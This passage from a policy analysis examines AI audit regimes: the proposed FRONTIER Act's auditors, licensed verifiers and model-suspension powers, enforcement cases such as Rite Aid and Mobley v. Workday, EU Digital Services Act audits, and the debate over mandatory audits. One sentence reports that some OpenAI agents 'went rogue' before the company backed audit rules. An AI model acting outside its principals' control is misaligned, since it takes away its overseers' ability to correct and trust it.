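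A company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier, so one that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned $40 million would face no outside audit, however capable its models were. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defends the tiers because they let smaller innovators "spend their time building new technologies" (statement in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). That is a good reason to exempt a start-up with a small budget, but it only weakly justifies exempting a company that has spent $12 billion. Officials could raise the thresholds later but not lower them.

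The bill covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised. The risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An auditor would therefore have no duty to look for discrimination.

### The annual compliance audit

A large developer would have to hire its first auditor within a year of the law's enactment. The auditor would check whether the company had "substantially complied" with its own framework, describe any material departures, and assess its internal controls. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to pass an audit by making only vague promises.

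Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result. These rules would prevent an openly corrupt deal, but the auditor the bill calls a "third party" would be closer to a second party because the developer would still choose it.

The auditor would have a right to access all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of anything the company had published. But the company could require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The company would have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

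### Licensed verifiers

For very large developers, an IVO would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. It could therefore object to the 80% limit itself, which addresses the main weakness of a compliance audit. It would examine the company's internal use of models as well as public releases.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, which Gujarat's auditors lacked.

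An IVO would have to report at least every six months. Each report would then lead to a fixed series of steps:

1. The IVO sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
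4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The IVO would have to send an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer held, for example because a model had developed new abilities. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. These assessments would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, except that officials would decide when to use them.

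None of these steps has to happen before a release. A very large developer could receive a report in January, release a new model in February and not get the IVO's opinion of that model until July, unless the IVO or the government acted sooner.

### What would count as safe enough?

The IVO would have to decide whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, this means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, if B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, a model passes when:

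B > p × L

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 5%, so an IVO that estimated it at 2% would approve the safeguards, and one that estimated it at 8% would not. Testing cannot settle this disagreement, because nobody can observe how often a model causes a catastrophe if it has never been used.

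The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits were $200 billion, the same formula would allow a probability of almost 20%. The company and its customers would receive most of those benefits, while the harm might fall on other people. The Under Secretary could limit the problem by setting minimum requirements for assessments, and would need to, because developers would otherwise have a reason to choose the IVO with the most optimistic estimates.

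### What if a developer ignores the report?

A developer that failed to hire an IVO, denied it access or missed a reporting deadline could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Going 90 days without an IVO could therefore cost up to $90 million. State frontier laws cap total penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, which compared those caps with similar penalties in the June draft.

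The list of violations does not include rejecting the IVO's recommendations. A developer could describe minimal plans, receive an opinion that they were inadequate, and send both to the government on time. The effect of a bad report therefore depends heavily on the Under Secretary's licensing rules, which have not been written and would have to specify when corrective action is compulsory.

The public would see part of the report, but a company could redact trade secrets, security details and its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last category might cover much of what a reader wants to know. The company would have to describe and justify each redaction, and federal or state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review any that seemed too broad. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside Anthropic included no comparable review.

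A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct resulted in deaths or serious injuries. The person suing would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small evaluator might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But the immunity would also cover carelessness, so the main penalty for a poor assessment would be losing the licence.

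### The power to suspend a model

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill would not require the government to approve each model in advance.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. Before it was issued, the developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within another 30. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

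The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not repeat its June 2026 export order against Anthropic on that ground, though it might cite a different national security reason. Under the bill, Anthropic would have received a statement of the basis for the order and had a right to a hearing. But the restrictions might not have ended any sooner, because they lasted 18 days and courts could review a provisional order during its 45 days only on constitutional grounds.

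### Who should do the checking?

The bill relies on private verifiers that barely exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government should check developers itself at first, then hand the work to approved private firms as a market develops. ARI's fuller plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would eventually have the government assign a verifier for each type of risk. That would remove the developer's choice of auditor, as the Gujarat reform did for factories.

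*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) similarly suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from nothing. It criticises another proposed framework, which would require the federal testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate every model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, a serious limitation for such a small centre.

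The FRONTIER Act's sponsors allowed for the shortage of verifiers by having the duty to hire an IVO begin a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. Congress's auditors would report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence. The drawback is that the duty could take years to apply. If the law passed in January 2027 and the first licence came a year later, developers would have until January 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until that summer.

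Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, concedes that the bill is "not perfect" but argues that Congress needs one that can pass. As of 17 September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

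### Rival proposals

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Republican, said that developers should "show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, and that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Much of the bill overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, but the SAFE AI Act would leave states free to adopt stricter rules.

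The MONITOR Act, another federal proposal, would require developers to get a license for each release, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them go ahead unless the government intervened. Licensing gives officials the most power over unsafe models, but a slow or cautious agency could also hold back safe ones.

California legislators introduced a package of bills on 7 December 2026 that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, set safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

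| Text | Status | Outside audit of the company | Check on a model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No yearly audit | Developer's own report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yearly | Developer's own report |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | No outside check |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | No; they concern standards, registration or licensing for auditors | No |
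| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025 | No | Developer's evaluation, with outside evaluators under a voluntary code |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Yearly, plus IVO reports at least every six months for the largest developers | Developer's own report; the government could suspend a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | An outside check | The government could stop a model in an emergency |

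### What would happen to the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. This ban has no end date, while the one in the June draft was limited to three years, but it covers fewer subjects. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, so New York City could keep its bias audits because they are a duty on employers.

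Obernolte and Trahan argue that a single national standard would be clearer for developers than a patchwork of state laws. Jacobs wants federal law to be "a floor – not a ceiling". The sponsors' argument is stronger for paperwork than for the substance of audits, because a developer could easily give several states the same audit report, while a federal ban would prevent any state from asking for a better report.

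It is unclear whether the word "new" would exempt existing state laws. If it did not, and Congress passed the July text before 2028, the first Illinois audit might never take place. The largest developers would instead face a more demanding check, but only after the government had licensed someone to carry it out.

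## How can an audit duty be enforced?

A law that requires audits, like the one in Illinois, needs a way to deal with developers that skip the audit or ignore its findings. Someone has to notice the failure, someone needs the legal power to act on it, and the penalty has to be larger than what the company gained. New York City's fines could exceed $500,000 a year for one tool, but the city rarely found violations.

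| Tool | Who has to notice | Who can act | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld approval | The approving body, when the application arrives | A regulator or notified body | All sales until the system passes |
| Refusal to buy | The buyer | The buyer | The contract |
| Fine | A regulator, or someone who alerts it | The regulator | Money, up to a legal limit |
| Ban or withdrawal | A regulator, or someone who alerts it | The regulator or a court | Future income from the system |
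| Deletion of a model | A regulator, or someone who alerts it | The regulator or a court | The cost of building the model |
| Lawsuit | The person harmed | That person, alone or in a group | Damages and legal fees |
| Action against the auditor | Whoever rechecks the audit | A licensing body, or someone who relied on the audit | The auditor's licence or money |

### Before use: withheld approval and refused contracts

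A regulator can enforce an audit duty by withholding approval to sell. It can easily notice a missing audit because developers have to apply before selling, and it can act before anyone is harmed. A refusal costs the developer every sale it would have made. China's internet regulator can withhold approval for public chatbots, and EU notified bodies will be able to do so for some facial recognition systems from December 2027.

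A developer can try to avoid the check by falsely claiming that its product does not need one. The regulator then has to notice this, which is as hard as noticing a missing audit.

A public buyer can enforce an audit duty without a new enforcement agency. It can require an audit in the tender, read the full report and refuse to sign the contract. The threat of refusal is strongest when the buyer is large, since a developer can afford to lose a small town's business but perhaps not a national health service's. The threat also depends on the buyer caring about the result. A US agency that wants a product quickly may classify it as low-impact instead of refusing it.

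### Rite Aid and the Federal Trade Commission

After a system is in use, a regulator can punish a company for failing to test it even if no law requires an audit. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without assessing whether the technology was accurate or biased, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm in hundreds of stores. The system falsely tagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters, according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023).

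Rite Aid's settlement with the FTC of 19 December 2023 barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC relied on its general power over unfair business practices and on an earlier settlement that it said Rite Aid had broken. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that the company would have to set up a monitoring programme if it later wanted to use such a system for certain purposes.

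Rite Aid also had to tell its partners to delete images the system had collected, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Rite Aid can’t use facial recognition tech for 5 years* (2023). The order extended to algorithms built from those images. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models trained on its users' pictures. Deletion takes away what a company gained by using data it had no right to use. It is harder to justify when a company has only skipped an audit, because the untested model may be sound.

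The FTC's ban came 11 years after Rite Aid first used facial recognition. Chain Store Age's *Rite Aid won't use facial recognition* quotes the company's reply that it had stopped more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The ban therefore probably had little effect on Rite Aid, though it showed other retailers that failing to test could itself be illegal.

In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that the software had no racial or gender bias. But in December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write customer reviews, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation. Although the Rytr case was not about testing, a commission that gives this much weight to innovation seems less likely to ban a company from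 using an untested system.

### Mobley v. Workday

An injured person can sue without waiting for a regulator. Derek Mobley says companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs (HR Dive, 2026). In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. The federal discrimination laws he cited do not require audits.

Workday argued that these laws did not apply to it because the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She accepted that a supplier could be an employer's "agent" if the employer had delegated part of the hiring to the supplier's software. The law firm Seyfarth quotes her as reasoning that Workday's tools "are alleged to perform a traditional hiring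 function". An ordinary spreadsheet would not make its supplier an agent, because employers don't delegate decisions to it. By this reasoning, the developer of the supermarket chain's hiring program could be liable too, even though New York's audit law puts no duty on the developer.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. On 6 March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can use the federal age discrimination law to challenge a practice with a disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that applicants cannot, so a higher court could still reject the claim. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue nationwide claims under California law. In July she refused Workday permission for an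 early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to reject separate nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

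The size of the group matters because few lawyers would take a small claim on its own. Assuming each person's claim is worth $5,000, a group of 15,000 people would have claims worth $75 million. A company might ignore the threat of one such claim but would have to take the group seriously.

Workday's filings also show how hard it is to prove discrimination without good records. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. A pre-deployment audit that tested for age discrimination, followed by logs of whom the software scored, would have given both sides better evidence. New York's compulsory audits don't cover age, so they would not have provided that evidence.

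### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley at first, arguing in a brief that Workday was acting as an agent of the employers and as an employment agency, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump then ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department, on 23 April 2025, to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws.

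Disparate impact is the theory that fits most biased software, since developers rarely intend to exclude anyone. The federal agencies can still act against intentional discrimination, so the EEOC could bring another case like the one against iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected older applicants. But it would now be unlikely to act against the hiring program for its impact ratio of 0.70 without evidence that someone intended the result.

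Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII. State agencies can also enforce their own laws. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion against disparate impact guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted fewer federal cases and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs.

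Private plaintiffs have a harder time getting evidence than a regulator does. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, but an applicant needs grounds for a lawsuit before a court will order the employer to hand over anything. Most rejected applicants do not know whether software scored them, let alone how it scored everyone else.

### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

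Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), audits are compulsory and the regulator can investigate without a complaint, although the law mostly concerns services that are already running. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. If the audit opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The company must then publish a report on how it will carry them out, or explain why it won't. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

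The accountancy firm KPMG, which does some of these audits itself, compared the first two rounds in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026):

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Positive opinions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
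| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A service can meet most of its duties and still get a negative overall opinion. In the second round, services did worst on the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative opinion on that duty.

Auditors were more cautious about the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal products or harm to children. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mainly checked whether a company had documented its process. Three large accountancy firms did 17 of the audits. Only FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), gave a negative opinion on these duties.

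X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that they might conflict with the outcome of a Commission investigation. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which followed guidance from an industry group and gave no opinion on duties the Commission was investigating. In the second round, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty. KPMG's percentages appear to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so some of the apparent improvement may come from auditors withholding opinions.

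The DSA also requires a platform to assess the risks before it adds a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after overlooking this step. According to Albert, at least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do such an assessment, but they did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

### What fines followed?

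The fines came from the Commission's own investigations. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, after an investigation it had opened a year before the first audit reports appeared. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million because Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu had not published an audit by December 2025.

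In July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over unsafe and counterfeit goods, the largest DSA fine so far. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The fine concerned the company's risk duties, on which its first auditor had reached no conclusion, so a reader who relied on that audit would have learned little about the problem.

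Each marketplace also had to submit a plan for correcting the breach. Temu faced periodic penalties if it failed to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), and the Commission backed Temu's plan on 26 October. Without this kind of follow-up, a profitable company could pay the fine and continue the breach.

Repeated audits do not force a company to change. In the third round, which companies began publishing in late 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The site had again refused to introduce age checks for all visitors, saying they would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports do not establish whether users are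 safe.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four yearly risk assessments, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, enough to outweigh the profit from many kinds of violation.

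### When the auditor is at fault

DSA auditors may withhold opinions because they fear liability. Albert thinks they worry that a clear conclusion could later conflict with the Commission's and expose them to a legal challenge. If the law punishes auditors for wrong opinions but not for withheld ones, they have a reason to say nothing about the riskiest matters. A regulator could counter this by requiring an opinion whenever the auditor has enough evidence, and by protecting auditors who turn out to be wrong after careful work.

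Dishonest auditing needs a different response. Albert reports that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. A regulator can impose such a penalty only if it inspects the evidence behind an audit or has someone repeat the measurements, as in Gujarat.

People harmed by a system will usually find it hard to sue its auditor, because they have no contract with the audit firm. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on accounts that an accountancy firm had carelessly approved. New York's highest court would not let the lender sue for negligence, though it left open a claim for fraud. The judges feared that one mistake could expose accountants to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. An auditor of widely used hiring software could similarly face claims from millions of applicants.

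A law could let those applicants sue careless auditors, with a cap on total damages. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect licensed verifiers from most claims.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour rewards a company for passing an audit or doing its own tests. The law might give the company complete immunity from some claims, reduce its penalties, or presume that it took reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise. Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed, used such a presumption. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through testing, including red-teaming.

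Employers in New York might be less reluctant to publish a low impact ratio if the law protected them, for example by preventing applicants from using the ratio as evidence while the employer promptly fixed the program.

A safe harbour could protect a harmful system that has passed its audit. Suppose the hiring program passes with an impact ratio of 0.82 on old applications, but the ratio falls to 0.65 in use. Without a safe harbour, the developer expects lawsuits to cost it $1 million if it does nothing, so it saves money by fixing the program for $200,000. If passing the audit gives it complete immunity, it saves the $200,000 by leaving the program alone, and the rejected applicants cannot recover anything.

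US medical device law has produced this kind of result. In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst during an operation on Charles Riegel. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that he and his wife could not sue over the catheter's safety under state law, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved it after the agency's most demanding review. The Court noted that these reviews took an average of 1,200 hours. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, and a test that short would be a much weaker basis for denying people a remedy.

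Connecticut has moved in the opposite direction. Since 1 October 2026, it has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). That should stop an employer from simply blaming the software, though a court might still consider whether the employer had tested it.

A narrower safe harbour would cover only the version and risks the auditor examined. It would end when the developer substantially changed the system or learned that it was causing harm. A presumption of reasonable care would be safer than immunity, because an injured person could try to show that the audit was inadequate. But any safe harbour makes passing the audit more valuable, so a developer that can choose its own auditor has more reason to look for a lenient one.

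## Should audits be voluntary or mandatory?

A safe harbour still leaves a company free to skip the audit. Americans have debated mandatory audits since at least 13 April 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. The NTIA advises the president and cannot impose rules on AI companies, so the replies mostly addressed what Congress and other agencies should do.

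### Who wanted what in 2023

Several business groups opposed compulsory outside audits, according to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024). The Business Roundtable wanted companies to assess themselves, and TechNet, which represents technology companies, called a mandate premature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for a flexible, voluntary framework based on risk. The Business Software Alliance, however, wanted the law to require impact assessments from both developers and deployers.

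The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, replied that voluntary evaluations were not enough. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, wanted mandatory audits backed by clear legal standards and enforceable remedies, without which it expected "no meaningful impact" (CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023)). The NTIA also listed Anthropic, an AI developer, among those who favoured mandatory audits or red-teaming for models that might have dangerous abilities.

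In *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) made one of the most detailed cases for mandatory audits. The four worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, but wrote in their own names. They wanted the law to require third-party audits of the model and the developer's governance, before and after deployment, and to give the government the power to block a sufficiently harmful model. In a survey they cited, 98% of AI governance experts supported third-party model audits, though an expert can support such audits without wanting a law that requires them.

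Thornton and colleagues conceded two of their opponents' main points, that there were too few independent auditors and no established criteria for judging these models. They therefore told the government to support standards and fund research "immediately" and to require audits "soon".

In March 2024 the NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent audits and inspections of AI with a high risk of harming people's rights or safety.

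### How OpenAI's position changed

The NTIA summarised OpenAI's comment as saying that voluntary commitments "should suffice", at least on issues such as pre-deployment testing. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) is more qualified. It sees a role for voluntary commitments "even before new laws are fully implemented" and supports licensing for future versions of the most capable models, under which developers might have to assess risks before deployment.

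| Date | What OpenAI supported |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Voluntary commitments on testing; licences for developers of the most capable future models |
| March 2025 | Voluntary federal testing, with protection from liability and from state laws on frontier models |
| June 2026 | Compulsory yearly audits by an independent third party; federal testing without approval of releases |
| September 2026 | Binding national safety rules; two California laws on auditors; parts of the FRONTIER Act |

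OpenAI made its most strongly voluntary proposal in a letter to the White House from Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs. Companies would work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and those that took part would get liability protection. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI recommended yearly outside audits of whether large developers comply with safety requirements, according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI rejected blanket safe harbours but still wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety.

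By September, OpenAI was saying that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described the company's support for parts of the FRONTIER Act as the first time it had backed a federal audit mandate. The June blueprint had already proposed such a mandate, so only OpenAI's support for a bill before Congress was new.

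OpenAI seems to have moved the other way on government approval. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to fund more testing but reject any requirement for federal sign-off before a release, according to people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). This does not strictly contradict the 2023 comment, because a licence to develop powerful models differs from approval of each release. But OpenAI has become keener on audits while resisting a stronger control similar to one it once supported.

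Lehane attributes OpenAI's support for bills it had not previously endorsed to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The announcement also followed incidents in which some of OpenAI's agents "went rogue", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) is more suspicious, because a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's list. It adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally funds a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. Outsiders can't determine the company's motives, so a better test would be whether it supports a rule that would burden it, such as letting a regulator choose its auditor.

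### Could a law freeze immature methods?

If a law prescribes today's tests, companies may have to keep using them after researchers find better ones. For example, New York City based its 2021 audit law on the impact ratio from the 1978 federal guidelines, despite the ratio's known faults. Tests of frontier models become outdated much faster.

Opponents of a mandate can object indefinitely that national and international standards are still developing. The Business Software Alliance opposed California's two auditor bills in September 2026 partly for this reason, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). TechNet had called a mandate premature three years earlier. Companies have little reason to pay for better standards if no one has to meet them, and the NTIA expected a legal requirement to encourage stronger evaluations.

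Europe's experience supports both sides. The AI Act led standards bodies to write standards that might not otherwise exist, but the standards came late and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The immaturity of auditing is therefore a good reason to keep test methods out of a statute and to set start dates carefully, but a weaker reason to let a company refuse any examination.

### Cost, delay and the supply of auditors

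Figures on what a mandate would cost are scarce, and several come from organisations with an interest in the answer.

| | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an AI audit | "Hundreds of thousands of dollars" | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023, cited by the NTIA |
| Cost of a limited audit of a frontier developer | $300,000–$600,000 | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Cost of a more thorough one | $1 million or more | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
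| Time for an outside evaluation | At least 20 working days in most cases | EU code of practice, July 2025 |
| Government access before others get the model | Up to 30 days | US executive order, June 2026 |
| People evaluating frontier safety full-time | A few hundred | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |

The Certification Working Group told the NTIA that audits cost little compared with developing the technology. That is clearly true of the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would start with companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A $1 million audit would add about 0.3% to average annual spending of $333 million. A start-up with revenue of $3 million a year would spend a tenth of it on a $300,000 audit.

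A uniform audit duty would therefore favour large firms. According to The Next Web, large companies would easily meet OpenAI's proposed rules, while smaller ones would have to hire new teams. Lehane responds that the rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. This largely answers the objection for frontier models, but it does not help a small company that sells hiring software. That company would need a cheaper audit, which is realistic because calculating impact ratios takes far less work than testing for cyberattack skills.

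Delay is less of a problem than it appears from the table if outsiders can test while the developer finishes its own checks. Finding a fault near the end makes delay a bigger problem, but the public may need that delay.

The shortage of auditors is harder to overcome. If 100 frontier evaluators were free to do audits, and each audit took ten people three months, they could complete 40 a year. That would be enough to audit every leading developer yearly, along with some individual models, but not every model and major update. Requiring more by law would probably lead to rushed work or unqualified auditors. Mandatory audits could also attract more people to the field by guaranteeing them work, though training them would take time.

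### Do companies share more when nobody forces them?

A company that cooperates voluntarily may tell testers about problems that it would hide from an enforcer. OpenAI's 2025 letter proposed voluntary cooperation in which the government would learn about the models and companies would get relief from state laws and protection for the information they shared. Existing testing agreements give this argument some support, since government testers have found faults before release and developers have dealt with them.

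Voluntary access can also be very limited. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with Astra. Nobody has compared what similar companies disclose with and without compulsion, so the size of compulsion's effect is unknown. Hugging Face told the NTIA that having to show results to a third party improves practice, because developers generally do not want to reveal poor work.

New York City's compulsory audits provide the best evidence for making audits voluntary. Some employers there paid for an audit and then kept it private, probably because they feared lawsuits. But a narrow safe harbour could reduce that fear without making audits voluntary.

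### Do the riskiest companies opt out?

Companies already offer third-party audits to attract customers, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* points out. In theory, this could make a law requiring audits unnecessary. If the company with the best hiring software publishes its audit, buyers will be suspicious of the companies that haven't. The second-best company then publishes its audit too, and so on until only the worst hasn't published one.

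For that to happen, buyers must notice when a vendor hasn't published an audit, care about it and be able to recognise a lenient one. The supermarket chain cares whether the program finds reliable staff, but wrongly rejecting an applicant does it little harm. It might even prefer a lenient audit that it could show a court. One commenter quoted by the NTIA expected the market to favour "lax audits", and the Gujarat experiment supports that concern.

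Some companies refuse voluntary checks, as Meta did when it declined to sign the EU's code of practice. Refusal does not prove that a company's models are less safe, and nobody has audited a random sample of refusers to check. A mandate makes refusal illegal but does not guarantee that everyone takes part, as New York's missing audits show. It helps only if a regulator looks for the companies that have refused.

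### Does competition punish the careful?

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. An audit would delay either release by four weeks and save the developer $40 million by catching an expensive fault. If only one developer waits, it loses $100 million of business to the other. One developer's results are:

| | Rival audits | Rival skips the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer audits | Gains $40 million | Loses $60 million |
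| Developer skips the audit | Gains $100 million | Gains nothing |

The developer makes more money by skipping the audit, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither audits, although both would be $40 million better off if both did. A law requiring both to audit would solve the problem, and the developers might welcome it.

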